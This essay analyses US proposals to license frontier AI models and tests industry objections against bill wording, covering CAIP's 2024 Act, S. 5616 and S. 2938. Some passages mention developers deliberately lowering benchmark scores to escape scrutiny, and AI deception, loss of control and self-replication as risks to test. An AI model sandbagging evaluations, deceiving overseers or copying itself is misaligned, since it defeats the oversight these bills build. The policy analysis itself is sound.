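# Which industry objections to AI licensing survive a narrowly drafted bill

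## AI licensing, the objections to it, and how to test them

AI licensing requires a developer to hold government permission to train, keep, release or run an AI model. Governments license medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors on the same principle. In the United States, the idea drew wide attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended it to a Senate subcommittee. Congress has not enacted it, and much of the AI industry, including OpenAI, has since argued against government approval before release.

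Proposals differ most in scope. A broad regime would cover many developers or ordinary uses of AI, even a hospital's scheduling tool. A narrow bill requires a license only for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and exempts almost everyone else. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a detailed model bill of this narrow kind, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. More recent texts, such as the FRONTIER Act and a draft by the AI company Anthropic, define their scope differently. Many of the industry's objections were developed in response to broad regimes, so an objection can be sound in general but not apply to a particular bill. Determining whether it applies requires checking the bill's wording.

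### Licenses and the rules that resemble them

Under a licensing requirement, a developer may not proceed until the government approves. Bills on frontier AI often contain other duties, and people tend to conflate these with licensing in public debate.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or file information but lets it release the model whatever the information shows. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work mainly this way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills, describes their core as a published safety framework in which the company explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does to reduce them. An audit adds an outside check on the developer's work. SB 53 leaves outside review optional, while Illinois's SB 315 makes it compulsory. Some proposals would also license the auditor, or independent verifier,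 which is different from licensing the model.

Liability operates after the harm. Nobody needs permission to release anything, and the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make developers careful.

Emergency orders come closest to licensing, because they can stop a model altogether. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let senior officials halt a dangerous model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The government would therefore have to act first and then prove its case, whereas licensing requires the developer to apply and wait.

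How long a developer waits for a license depends on the default on silence, an easily overlooked clause that sets what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, a slow agency turns the license into something like a notice period. If the prohibition continues until the agency responds, an understaffed office can block a model without giving a reason.

### Training compute

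A narrow bill needs a measurable threshold that separates frontier models from all others. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. CSIS defines the term as operations per second, but the thresholds in these bills are for total operations.

A common threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that carried out 10^15 operations every second would take about 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips working together would take about 116 days, and a small company could not buy, house and power that many. According to ARI, only the largest training runs today reach the threshold.

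Compute is still a rough guide to danger, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Drafters therefore often pair it with a spending or revenue threshold. ARI adds a floor of $100 million in training spending over the past year. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets the compute threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, but covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) accepts 10^26 as a placeholder until experts can define the frontier by what a model can do. A bill with several such thresholds sorts models or developers into tiers, each with its own duties.

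### How company positions moved

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I* summarizes Altman's May 2023 proposal as a new licensing agency, a defined set of safety standards, and compulsory independent audits. The proposal was aimed narrowly at powerful models. Microsoft's white paper *Governing AI*, published the same month, also proposed licensing, both for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them.

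IBM disagreed from the start. At the same hearing, Montgomery (2023) argued in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular high-risk uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. By October the company was blunter, writing in *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, an article in the Philippines' Inquirer Business, that "we should not create a licensing regime for AI." IBM predicted that licensing would raise costs, harm smaller companies and open-source developers, and give a few large firms permanent control of the market.

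Two years later Altman returned to the Senate and seemed to reverse himself. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarized his testimony as a rejection of any requirement that developers vet their systems before release, but the exchange was narrower than that. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union into a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed and warned against "pre-approval requirements", which he said would slow innovation. Neither man was responding to a narrowly drafted bill. When Senator Brian Schatz later asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and added that policy could easily go too far. The hearing is good evidence that both companies had become less supportive of prior approval, but weak evidence of how they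 would view a license that only a handful of laboratories would need.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal law in June 2026, but none proposed a license in the strict sense. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes close to proposing one. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. This compulsory evaluation differs from a license in two ways. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". And if CAISI ran late because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

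Even so, some readers saw a risk that compulsory testing would turn into a licensing regime. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, welcomed the choice of CAISI, arguing that a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests would prevent this.

Anthropic goes further. In its framework, it calls for some "way to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it lists several methods legislators could choose from. Under one, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, hired an evaluator without the necessary skill or independence, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found that a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards in place. The remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further covered models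 until the developer fixes the problem. Legislators could limit this power by requiring the agency to go through a court, and could also bar it from acting on its own opinion of the risk. Unlike under licensing, a developer would not need permission in advance. The difference is smaller in practice, though, because a company that skipped its evaluation could lose the right to release its next model.

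Google would give the work to a new body that the industry funds and a federal agency supervises, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers. The body would verify a laboratory's safety practices before launch, and the laboratory would attest that it had followed its own published framework. Google's chapter on frontier models does not expressly give the body power to stop a launch. It is also uncertain how firm the rest would be, because the white paper lists annual audits among the elements of meaningful policy, while Google's announcement of the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls them "voluntary".

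OpenAI's tone shifted again in September. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman spoke well of the voluntary federal review of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, describing it as a "productive process". A week later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules based on capability and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. This differs greatly from OpenAI's position at the 2025 hearing, though it still leaves the release decision with the company.

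OpenAI's change of position between 2023 and 2025 does not show which position was right. A company's motives don't settle whether its argument is right either. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Whether a rule would do that depends on whom it covers and what it costs them.

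### The objections in testable form

Opponents usually state their objections as predictions about licensing in general. To check an objection against a particular bill, a reader needs to restate it as a claim that the bill could make true or false.

| Objection | The claim to test |
|---|---|
| Harm to small firms | Companies far from the frontier would have to apply, or would bear costs that only the largest can absorb. |
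| Delay | Approval would hold up a release for longer than the developer's own safety testing already does. |
| Loss of ground to China | The delay or cost would be large enough for Chinese developers to overtake American ones or win their customers. |
| No agreed safety standard | The agency would have to rule on applications before experts agree on how to measure whether a model is safe enough. |
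| An incapable agency | The agency could not get the staff, computers and access it needs to judge applications by its deadline. |
| Arbitrary or political decisions | The wording would let officials refuse or stall an application for reasons unrelated to safety. |
| A ban on open weights | No developer could meet the conditions for a model that anyone may download, run and modify. |
| Unconstitutionality | A court would strike the license down, for instance as a demand for permission before protected speech. |

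Most of these objections come from the companies' own statements. The arguments about small firms and open source come from IBM's article. In 2025 Altman complained that a "long process" delayed new features in Europe, linked American influence to having the products people most want, and said he was nervous about "standards being set too early". In its blueprint, OpenAI urges Congress to build up CAISI's skills and staff before giving it large new duties, a mild form of the worry about capacity. The fear of arbitrary decisions gained force in 2026, when ARI, which favors strong regulation, complained that the administration was blocking releases on "unspecified criteria". Lehane warned that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". The constitutional argument comes more from lawyers than from company statements and builds on court rulings that computer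 code can count as speech.

Some of the claims depend on others. The argument about China assumes that licensing causes a delay or a cost, so a bill that removes both removes most of the argument. The arguments about standards and about the agency look alike, but one can hold without the other. Even excellent staff cannot apply a standard that does not exist, and an agency with a clear standard still needs people to apply it.

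### The test

The same six steps apply to every objection.

1. Find the strongest statement of it, preferably from someone who would bear the cost. A weak version is easy to answer and teaches nothing.
2. Name the fact about a bill that would make the objection true.
3. Find the clause that decides that fact. Definitions and deadlines matter more here than statements of purpose.
4. Put in real numbers: operations, dollars, days, staff.
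5. Give a verdict. The objection is *answered* if the text makes the claim false, *reduced* if the harm remains but affects fewer people or costs them less, and *surviving* if the text leaves it much as it was. It is *aimed at another part of the bill* if it would stand just as well with the licensing clause deleted.
6. Name the change in drafting that would alter the verdict.

The last verdict applies more often than one might expect. At the 2025 hearing, Cruz described California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before, as a "DMV for AI model registration", comparing it to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. But according to CSIS, one of the bill's most controversial provisions was a requirement to be able to shut a model down. Objections to that requirement may be valid, but they are not arguments against licensing.

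To illustrate the steps with a hypothetical case, suppose a bill requires a license to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, "counting the training of any model from which it derives". Alder, a company of twelve people, downloads an open-weight frontier model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and adapts it to read radiology reports. The adaptation takes 10^21 operations. Alder earns $2 million a year, and a license application costs $400,000 in testing and legal fees.

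The small-firm objection survives in its strongest form, which is that an application costs about the same whoever files it, so the burden is heaviest for those who earn least. This objection depends on a company like Alder having to apply. Alder must apply, even though its own training comes to one hundred-thousandth of the threshold, because the clause on derived models also counts the whole total of the model it started from. The application would cost Alder a fifth of its yearly revenue, compared with less than a hundredth of one percent for a laboratory with revenue of $5 billion.

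Two amendments would change that. The sponsor could count only the operations that the applicant itself performs. This would exempt Alder, but it would also let a large laboratory start from its own earlier model and count only the additional training. Or the sponsor could keep the counting rule and exempt any developer that spends less than $100 million a year on training. The large laboratory would then still need a license but Alder would not, which would answer the objection for companies like Alder. If the sponsor instead offered a $20,000 fast track, with a short application for systems presumed to pose no major security risk, Alder's cost would fall to one percent of revenue. The objection would be reduced but not answered, because Alder would still have to ask permission and wait for a reply.

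## The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model Act, clause by clause

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is a full draft statute for licensing frontier models, with definitions, deadlines and prison terms. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which has since closed, posted it in March 2024 and formally announced it on April 9. The draft had no sponsor in Congress. It was model legislation, text that an advocacy group writes for legislators to borrow from. On the web page that first carried the draft, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), CAIP invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of it.

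Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director and a former product safety litigator, was responsible for writing and editing the text. He gave his reasons a year later in an appeal to donors. He argued that companies are under pressure to release products as fast as possible, and that a voluntary standard fails if even one of them ignores it. He also thought advocates had wasted an opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from Altman and others alarmed Congress, because they had no concrete policy to offer. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework that September, but no bill. CAIP wanted to have a finished text ready in case a disaster made Congress want one.

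In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed the Act section by section soon after its release. He agreed with most of the core design but criticized many of the details. He skipped what he took to be standard drafting and at first left the rulemaking sections to Google's AI model Gemini, so his account is more reliable on the permits than on the agency's procedures.

### The four tiers

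The Act would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into four tiers of concern.

A low-concern system has no capabilities likely to pose a major security risk. The agency would initially presume that a system is low-concern if its final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations. Developers of low-concern systems would have no duties.

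The Act classes a system trained with at least 10^24 operations as medium-concern unless it belongs in a higher tier. This threshold is a hundredth of the 10^26 common in later proposals. Ten thousand chips of the kind described earlier would reach it in about 28 hours, and Mowshowitz thought it was too low. The developer of a medium-concern system does not need a license, but must register a training plan and test the system every month. The plan states who is training the system, where, for what purpose, and the maximum compute they will use. If the system scores 80 percent on any of the benchmarks listed in the Act, it becomes high-concern, and the developer must report the result and stop training. The plan must also include the system's final benchmark scores, which is odd because the developer has to register it before training begins.

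A system is high-concern if it has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if its capabilities are at or very near the frontier of AI development. The second criterion covers models whose dangers nobody yet fully understands. Because it is relative, a model that needs a permit one year could drop out of the tier once others overtake it, provided it has no dangerous capability. By September 1 each year, the head of the agency would review the thresholds for high concern and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted the agency to also remove thresholds that had become unnecessary.

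The Act leaves the definition of an extremely high-concern system to the agency, which would have 12 months to write it and 30 months to write the rules for deployment. For about a year and a half, the category could exist without rules for approving the systems in it. The Act lists what the agency should consider in those rules, including whether developers have mathematical proof that the system is safely aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to copy itself without human help or to assist with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expected that no system powerful enough for this tier could meet such conditions with present methods, so he saw the tier as in effect a ban until the methods improved.

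### The four permits

The Act divides the work of building and releasing a high-concern system into four activities and requires the developer to get a separate permit for each.

| Permit | What it allows | What requires a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Holding one specific collection of AI hardware | A substantial change or addition to that hardware |
| Training | Training one particular system | Adding features that the original permit did not include |
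| Model weights | Possessing one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Possessing a different set |
| Deployment | Offering the final version of a model to a specific set of users | A substantial change to the model or to its users |

A laboratory that built a new data center, trained a model there and sold access to the model would need all four. For its next model, trained on the same machines, it would need three more.

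How often a developer had to reapply would depend on how officials interpreted "features." Mowshowitz asked Gemini, and its answer was that a customized chatbot built on top of the model would count as a new feature, and even a button for clearing the chat history might, but an improvement in the model's speed or efficiency would not. This reading has no legal weight, but the quoted wording does not rule it out. The result would be perverse, since efficiency gains matter more for safety than buttons do. A sponsor could fix this by adding one sentence that limits "features" to changes in what the model itself can do.

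Each applicant submits a plan. For hardware, the plan explains how the applicant will identify its customers and keep out hackers and thieves. For training, it states the maximum capabilities the system is intended to have and explains why they would be safe. It also describes how the applicant expects those capabilities to develop and what it will do, including a full halt, if that theory is wrong. For deployment, the applicant needs evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, and the means to monitor the system and shut it down. The agency would score these plans and the applicant's reputation instead of checking them against fixed requirements. It could attach conditions such as outside audits, limits on compute or compulsory insurance. A grandfather clause covers systems that already exist.

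### The fast track

The permit section also contains a fast track, with a form of less than two pages. The Act lists the kinds of system that should qualify: search engines, image generators, self-driving cars, navigation, fraud detection, recommendation engines, mineral prospecting, and forecasts of the weather or the economy. Fast-track applicants, research projects and open-source projects pay no application fee, and small businesses are to get some form of support. The Act does not set the fee for everyone else.

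Mowshowitz objected that the list sorts systems by use, when the danger depends on what a system can do. He was particularly uneasy about image generators and would have preferred an easy waiver for anyone whose work could not create new dangers. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his request, saw a "potentially huge hole" in the treatment of powerful models built for narrow tasks. Robins suggested that the best way to predict supply and demand might be to forecast the future of the whole planet. A developer could then train a system purely for economic forecasting, which is on the list, and end up with one that has broad abilities.

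With a list of uses, an applicant knows in advance which form to file. A sponsor could keep the list and close much of the gap by requiring fast-track applicants to report their scores on the benchmarks that the medium tier already uses, and sending anyone at 80 percent or above to full review. This could catch Robins's forecaster. It would also catch a small firm that had adapted a frontier model for a harmless purpose, because the adapted model would probably still score well. Mowshowitz accepted that there was a case for leaving such firms alone, and guessed that the fast track was mainly for them.

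### Sixty days and three judges

The head of the agency would appoint human officials called "AI Judges". Three of them, picked at random, would decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. The panel would have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions.

The deadline is less firm than it looks. According to Mowshowitz, the Act explicitly addresses the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet it. He mentions no rule that would turn a missed deadline into an approval, and Robins praised the Act for favoring refusal in contested cases. The prohibition therefore appears to continue if the agency doesn't respond in time.

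Random selection makes it harder to steer an application to a friendly panel, but it also means that similar applications can get different decisions. Mowshowitz thought this was bad for both business and safety. A developer whose application failed might also resubmit it in the hope of getting a more lenient panel, and he saw no easy way to prevent this.

An unsuccessful applicant can appeal to a board with a fixed membership, which can review the case from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz called this structure backwards. Criminal courts give defendants extra protection because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but in licensing the worse mistake is approving a dangerous model. He would have given developers lower hurdles but fewer attempts. His argument is stronger for a model that could cause a catastrophe than for one that is merely near the frontier, and the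 Act sends both through the same procedure. The Act does provide some pressure toward strictness because, as Robins noted, a second agency official has legal standing to challenge the agency's head for being too lax.

### Three applicants

Suppose a company trains a weather model with 10^22 operations. The model is low-concern, and the company has no dealings with the agency. Its next model takes 3 × 10^24 operations, and accounts differ on how the Act treats it. Green-Lowe (2024) wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the Act explicitly exempts weather models. Mowshowitz found weather forecasting on the fast-track list, which would mean a short application rather than an exemption.

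The fast track may not matter for this company. It shortens permit applications, and a weather model would need a permit only if officials decided that being the best at forecasting made it frontier AI. The medium tier is more likely to be a problem, because the definition that Mowshowitz quotes is based on compute and makes no exception for purpose. If Green-Lowe is right about the exemption, the company files nothing. Otherwise it would have to register its training plan and run monthly tests on its model that were designed for a very different kind of system and that the model would fail harmlessly.

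**A start-up adapting an existing model.** Alder, the start-up in the earlier example, is a harder case. It used 10^21 operations to adapt a frontier model for radiology. The Act's compute rule is based on the "final training run", and if the adaptation counts as that run, Alder is at a thousandth of the 10^24 line and its product is low-concern. The definition of high concern leads to the opposite result, because it depends on capability, and Alder's product may keep most of the original model's abilities.

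The definitions do not make clear which rule takes precedence. The medium-tier definition expressly gives way to those of the higher tiers, but the low-tier definition has no such wording. Mowshowitz assumed that this kind of adaptation, usually called fine-tuning, would need a permit. If so, Alder would need one permit to train its version, another to possess the weights and a third to offer the product to hospitals. The grandfather clause might cover the model Alder downloaded, but would not obviously cover the altered version.

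Radiology is not on the fast-track list. If the agency let Alder use the fast track anyway, the company would file a few short forms and pay no fee. If not, it would have to file three full applications, with whatever help the agency offered small businesses. Alder could not safely ignore the question, because the Act makes it a misdemeanor to use or improve a frontier model without a permit. Two additions would settle Alder's position: a rule on whether an adapted model belongs in the same tier as the original, and an entry for small adaptations on the fast-track list.

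A frontier laboratory building the most capable model of its time needs all four permits. It applies for the hardware permit for its new cluster and for the training permit before the run begins. During training, it compares the model's progress with the predictions it gave the agency, and follows its plan for reporting or halting if the model develops unexpected abilities. It needs the third permit to keep the weights and the fourth to give customers access.

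The four reviews would take 240 days if they ran one after another and each took the full 60. Some could probably overlap with other work, for example if the laboratory applied for its training permit while the data center was still being built. The deployment review is the hardest to start early, since the permit is for the final version of the model. The laboratory also has the most to lose at that stage, because it has already paid for the hardware and the training run but still does not know what score will be enough. Mowshowitz, who supports permits for dangerous models, counted this among the Act's weaknesses and wanted more of the criteria to be definite requirements. After approval, a substantial change to the model or its users would require a new deployment permit.

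### What came bundled with the license

Besides permits, the Center for AI Policy's April announcement of the Act, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection. Congress could pass licensing and most of these other measures independently of each other.

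The liability section would make developers strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, with an exception for genuine error. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. Both private parties and the government could sue, and courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself on the grounds that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misbehavior. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but thought this version probably went too far.

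Green-Lowe later defended combining liability with regulation by arguing that a government never learns everything a company knows about its own product. A company that could still be sued after getting its permit has a reason to act on what it knows. This is a good argument for having both, but it doesn't show that either depends on the other. CAIP's 2025 revision of the Act limited private lawsuits to groups that had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage, and a sponsor could make the same change to the 2024 text without changing its permit rules.

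Criminal penalties are harder to separate from licensing, because a license requirement needs some sanction to enforce it. The most serious offenses, which carry 10 to 25 years in prison, include training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying on an application and defying an emergency order. Lesser offenses, which carry six months to a year, include using or improving a frontier model without a permit, submitting a knowingly misleading application, and deliberately lowering a model's benchmark scores to escape scrutiny.

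Mowshowitz noticed that these penalties give a developer determined to train a model a reason not to apply for a license. A developer who never applies commits a misdemeanor, while one who applies, is turned down and trains the model anyway commits a felony. He also thought that faking a low score deserved to be a felony, since it is like lying on an application. But he did not expect the prison terms to frighten honest developers, because the felonies require knowledge or outright defiance, which the government would have to prove. A sponsor who found the prison terms excessive could replace them with fines large enough to matter to a frontier laboratory, and the license requirement would still have force.

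The hardware permit applies to the equipment behind high-concern AI. A separate tracking section would set up a registry of high-performance AI chips and so reach people who never train a model. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that buying, giving away or transporting even one covered chip without the required form would be a crime. The 2025 revision would require reports only from wholesalers selling at least 100 specialized chips in a quarter. Tracking has little to do with judging individual permit applications. Green-Lowe explained that the government needs to know who is accumulating chips if it is ever to pause AI development.

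### Where the early attacks landed

Critics responded within days of the April announcement. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning one that forbids speech before it takes place. This objection is to licensing itself and would apply even if CAIP had published only the permit section.

Other objections concerned different parts of the Act. Matt Mittelsteadt, whom Mowshowitz quotes alongside Duffield, criticized the severability clause, which tells courts what to do with the rest of the Act if part of it is found unconstitutional. Chilson at first singled out the rulemaking section, which he read as an attempt to get around Congress and the courts. His later article for Reason spent one paragraph on the new agency and its permits and four on the Act's other powers. Deleting the license would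 remove some of these complaints but not others.

| Complaint | Raised by | Would it stand without the license? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need permission before building software | Duffield; Chilson in Reason | No |
| The agency would govern harmless uses such as weather forecasting | Chilson in Reason | Partly, since registration and monthly tests are separate from the permits |
| Open-source projects would have to identify their users | Chilson in Reason | Mostly no, if the duty comes from the permit criteria |
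| Moving one chip without a form would be a crime | Chilson in Reason | Yes |
| Officials could shut down the industry or seize equipment in an emergency | Chilson in Reason | Yes |
| The agency could evade checks by Congress and the courts | Chilson | Yes, for any rules it still made |
| The severability clause asks too much of the courts | Mittelsteadt | Yes |
| The agency would live on its own fines and fees | Chilson in Reason | Partly, since the fines would remain but permit fees would not |

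Chilson wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", which suggests similar treatment for both. But even if Green-Lowe was wrong about the exemption and a forecaster did need a permit, the form would be less than two pages long. The complaint about permission is stronger, because a frontier laboratory would need the government's consent at four points, on criteria that the agency had yet to write.

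Some critics took the project seriously. Mowshowitz showed the draft to an acquaintance who had done political work outside AI, who found it professionally drafted but thought it a serious mistake to create a new agency instead of using an existing one. A reader commenting on another copy of Mowshowitz's review, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, estimated that the Act contained at least 50 measures without precedent in federal law and argued that trying so many at once created too many ways to fail. The reader did not list them, so the number is only an impression, but the complaint is more about the size of the package than the idea of a license. CAIP's 2025 revision moved partway toward these critics. It relied on mandatory private audits checked by a small government office, which could still block a deployment if an audit did not satisfy it.

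## Other narrow bills compared

CAIP's 2025 revision still requires a permit. Most other narrow texts written since 2024 do not, although press reports sometimes describe them as approval regimes. Telling them apart requires checking six things in each: what brings a model under the bill, what the developer must do before release, who decides, how long the decision may take, what happens if the deadline passes, and who bears the burden of proof.

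The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced its revision, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. In the Senate, Mitt Romney and four colleagues had introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, in December 2024. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026.

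| | Responsible AI Act | S. 5616 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | $1 billion or more in training spending, except on narrow AI | Over 10^26 operations, if general-purpose or relevant to weapons or hacking | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | Frontier developers; press accounts give no threshold |
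| Before release | Private audit, then a permit | Run a standard test and notify the Commerce Department | Join the Energy Department's testing program | Publish a transparency report | No permission needed; outside evaluators assess models |
| Who decides | A new federal office | The developer, subject to a Commerce Department ban | The developer, once it has joined the program | The developer, subject to an emergency order | The developer, subject to a court order |
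| Deadline for a decision | None in CAIP's announcement | 90 days, plus 5 to notify | None | None, but orders expire after 45 or 90 days | None reported |
| Default on silence | Probably no release | Release is lawful | Unclear | Release is lawful | Release is lawful |
| Burden of proof | Developer | Government | Nobody has to prove anything | Government | Government |
| Is it a license? | Yes | No, a veto | No, a duty to take part | No, except for verifiers | No |

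### A permit based on a private audit

The Responsible AI Act requires an independent auditor to certify that a model has enough safeguards against a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, then reviews the audit and can demand further safeguards before it issues a deployment permit. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls this "permitting based on independent private audits". It is licensing in the strict sense, because the developer may not release the model without the permit.

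The revision covers far fewer companies than the 2024 Act. It exempts anyone who spends less than $1 billion on training and anyone who builds narrow AI with limited uses. The government would probably also need fewer experts, because private auditors would do much of the technical assessment. But an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. CAIP calls for independent auditors in its announcement but doesn't explain who would choose or pay them.

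The announcement also sets no deadline for the office to decide on a permit and includes no rule for what happens if the office misses one. Since a developer cannot deploy without the permit, a late decision would presumably keep the model off the market. A sponsor who adapted the text would have to add both the deadline and the rule.

As in 2024, the license comes with other measures, including security standards and customer checks for AI data centers, liability rules and emergency powers. The liability rules, at least, look milder. The 2024 Act made developers strictly liable, while the announcement of the revision refers to a "standard of care", which usually means a victim has to show that the developer fell short of it.

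### Notice and a possible veto

S. 5616 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and that people in the United States can use. The model must also be either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or cyber operations. A model above that threshold built only to design proteins would therefore count, although CAIP's revision might exempt it as narrow AI.

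The bill also limits the risks that officials may consider. A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would look at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and could not require tests for anything else. The under secretary in charge would have a year to design a standard evaluation. It would measure how far a model raises those risks above a baseline of what a person could do without access to a frontier model.

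The developer runs the evaluation itself, sends in the results and gives written notice that it wants to deploy. The under secretary can then choose whether to open a review, which must end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. The office can prohibit deployment if the under secretary finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security and tells the developer within five days of finishing the review.

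No clause makes the developer wait for the result of this review, although it looks like an approval process and the bill uses the heading "Pre-Deployment review". Section 9 forbids deploying a model only if the under secretary has already prohibited it.

If a laboratory gives notice on March 1 and the office accepts it the same day, the laboratory could open the model to customers on March 2. The office would have until May 30 to finish its review and until June 4 to announce a ban. Anyone who knowingly deployed the model after the ban would risk up to ten years in prison, but customers would already have used it for three months. If the laboratory had published the weights on March 2, the office could not recall the copies by banning the model in June.

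The Secretary of Commerce could close this gap under section 8(e), which allows rules on the timing of the developer's duties. A rule requiring notice 90 days before release would in effect create a waiting period. But the section provides only that the Secretary "may" issue such rules, so developers might not have to wait at all. The 90 days for a review run from acceptance of the notice, and the bill sets no time limit for accepting one. If the rule also started the waiting period at acceptance, an official who took a month to accept a notice would delay the release by a month.

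The bill also doesn't specify what happens if a review is late. American courts often let an agency act after a deadline when the statute sets no consequence for missing it, so the under secretary might still be able to ban a model on day 120. A clearer clause could follow federal merger law, under which companies planning a large merger notify the government, wait for a fixed period, and may go ahead if the government has not acted by then.

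A developer that loses can request a second review and then appeal to the Secretary, and each step has a 90-day limit. If the developer filed each request immediately and officials took all the time allowed, the final decision would come 280 days after the notice. The ban would be in force for the last 185 of those days.

The government has to make a finding before it can stop a release, so the burden of proof is formally on the under secretary, who must also explain the decision. The bill sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be. It also does not require the danger to be imminent, which makes this power easier to use than the emergency powers in later proposals. Still, a developer that hears nothing may release its model, so the power is a veto rather than a licensing requirement.

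Other parts of S. 5616 would work without the veto. Owners would have to report data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach the 10^26 threshold in under 12 days. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to identify their foreign customers. The bill authorizes $50 million for the office. The office could appoint up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil service rules and would borrow staff from at least eight other agencies.

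### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Some reporters mistook S. 2938 for a stricter bill. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit deployment until a model "meets the bill's required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria.

The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act requires developers of any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. On request, they must also hand over the system's code, training data, weights and details of its training. Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, but the program cannot fail a model. Its testers would attack the system as a skilled adversary might, collect data on the likelihood of serious incidents, and give the developer a formal report.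 The developer could still release the model if the report was alarming. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a duty to disclose information, which is close to the bill's text.

Whether S. 2938 could delay a release depends on the word "participate", which the bill does not define. If it means enrolling and cooperating, a laboratory that has enrolled and supplied everything the department requested may release its model now, even if the testers are busy until autumn. If it means completing the tests, the laboratory has to wait. That delay would be open-ended, even though no official had refused the release, because the bill sets no deadline for the testers. A sponsor could prevent this by stating in the bill that a developer participates once it has supplied the requested materials.

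The ambiguity is expensive because S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas $1 million a day is the maximum under S. 5616. The duty to participate also has no starting date, even though the department would have 90 days to set up the program. Read literally, the bill would forbid any new deployment during that time, because there would be no program to join. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and an effective date would fix it.

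The program would study a much wider range of harms than S. 5616 allows. Besides weapons and threats to infrastructure, S. 2938 lists loss of control, deception by AI systems, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. The list would be worrying in a licensing bill, because officials could refuse a permit over a predicted effect on jobs, but in S. 2938 it only affects what the testers look for.

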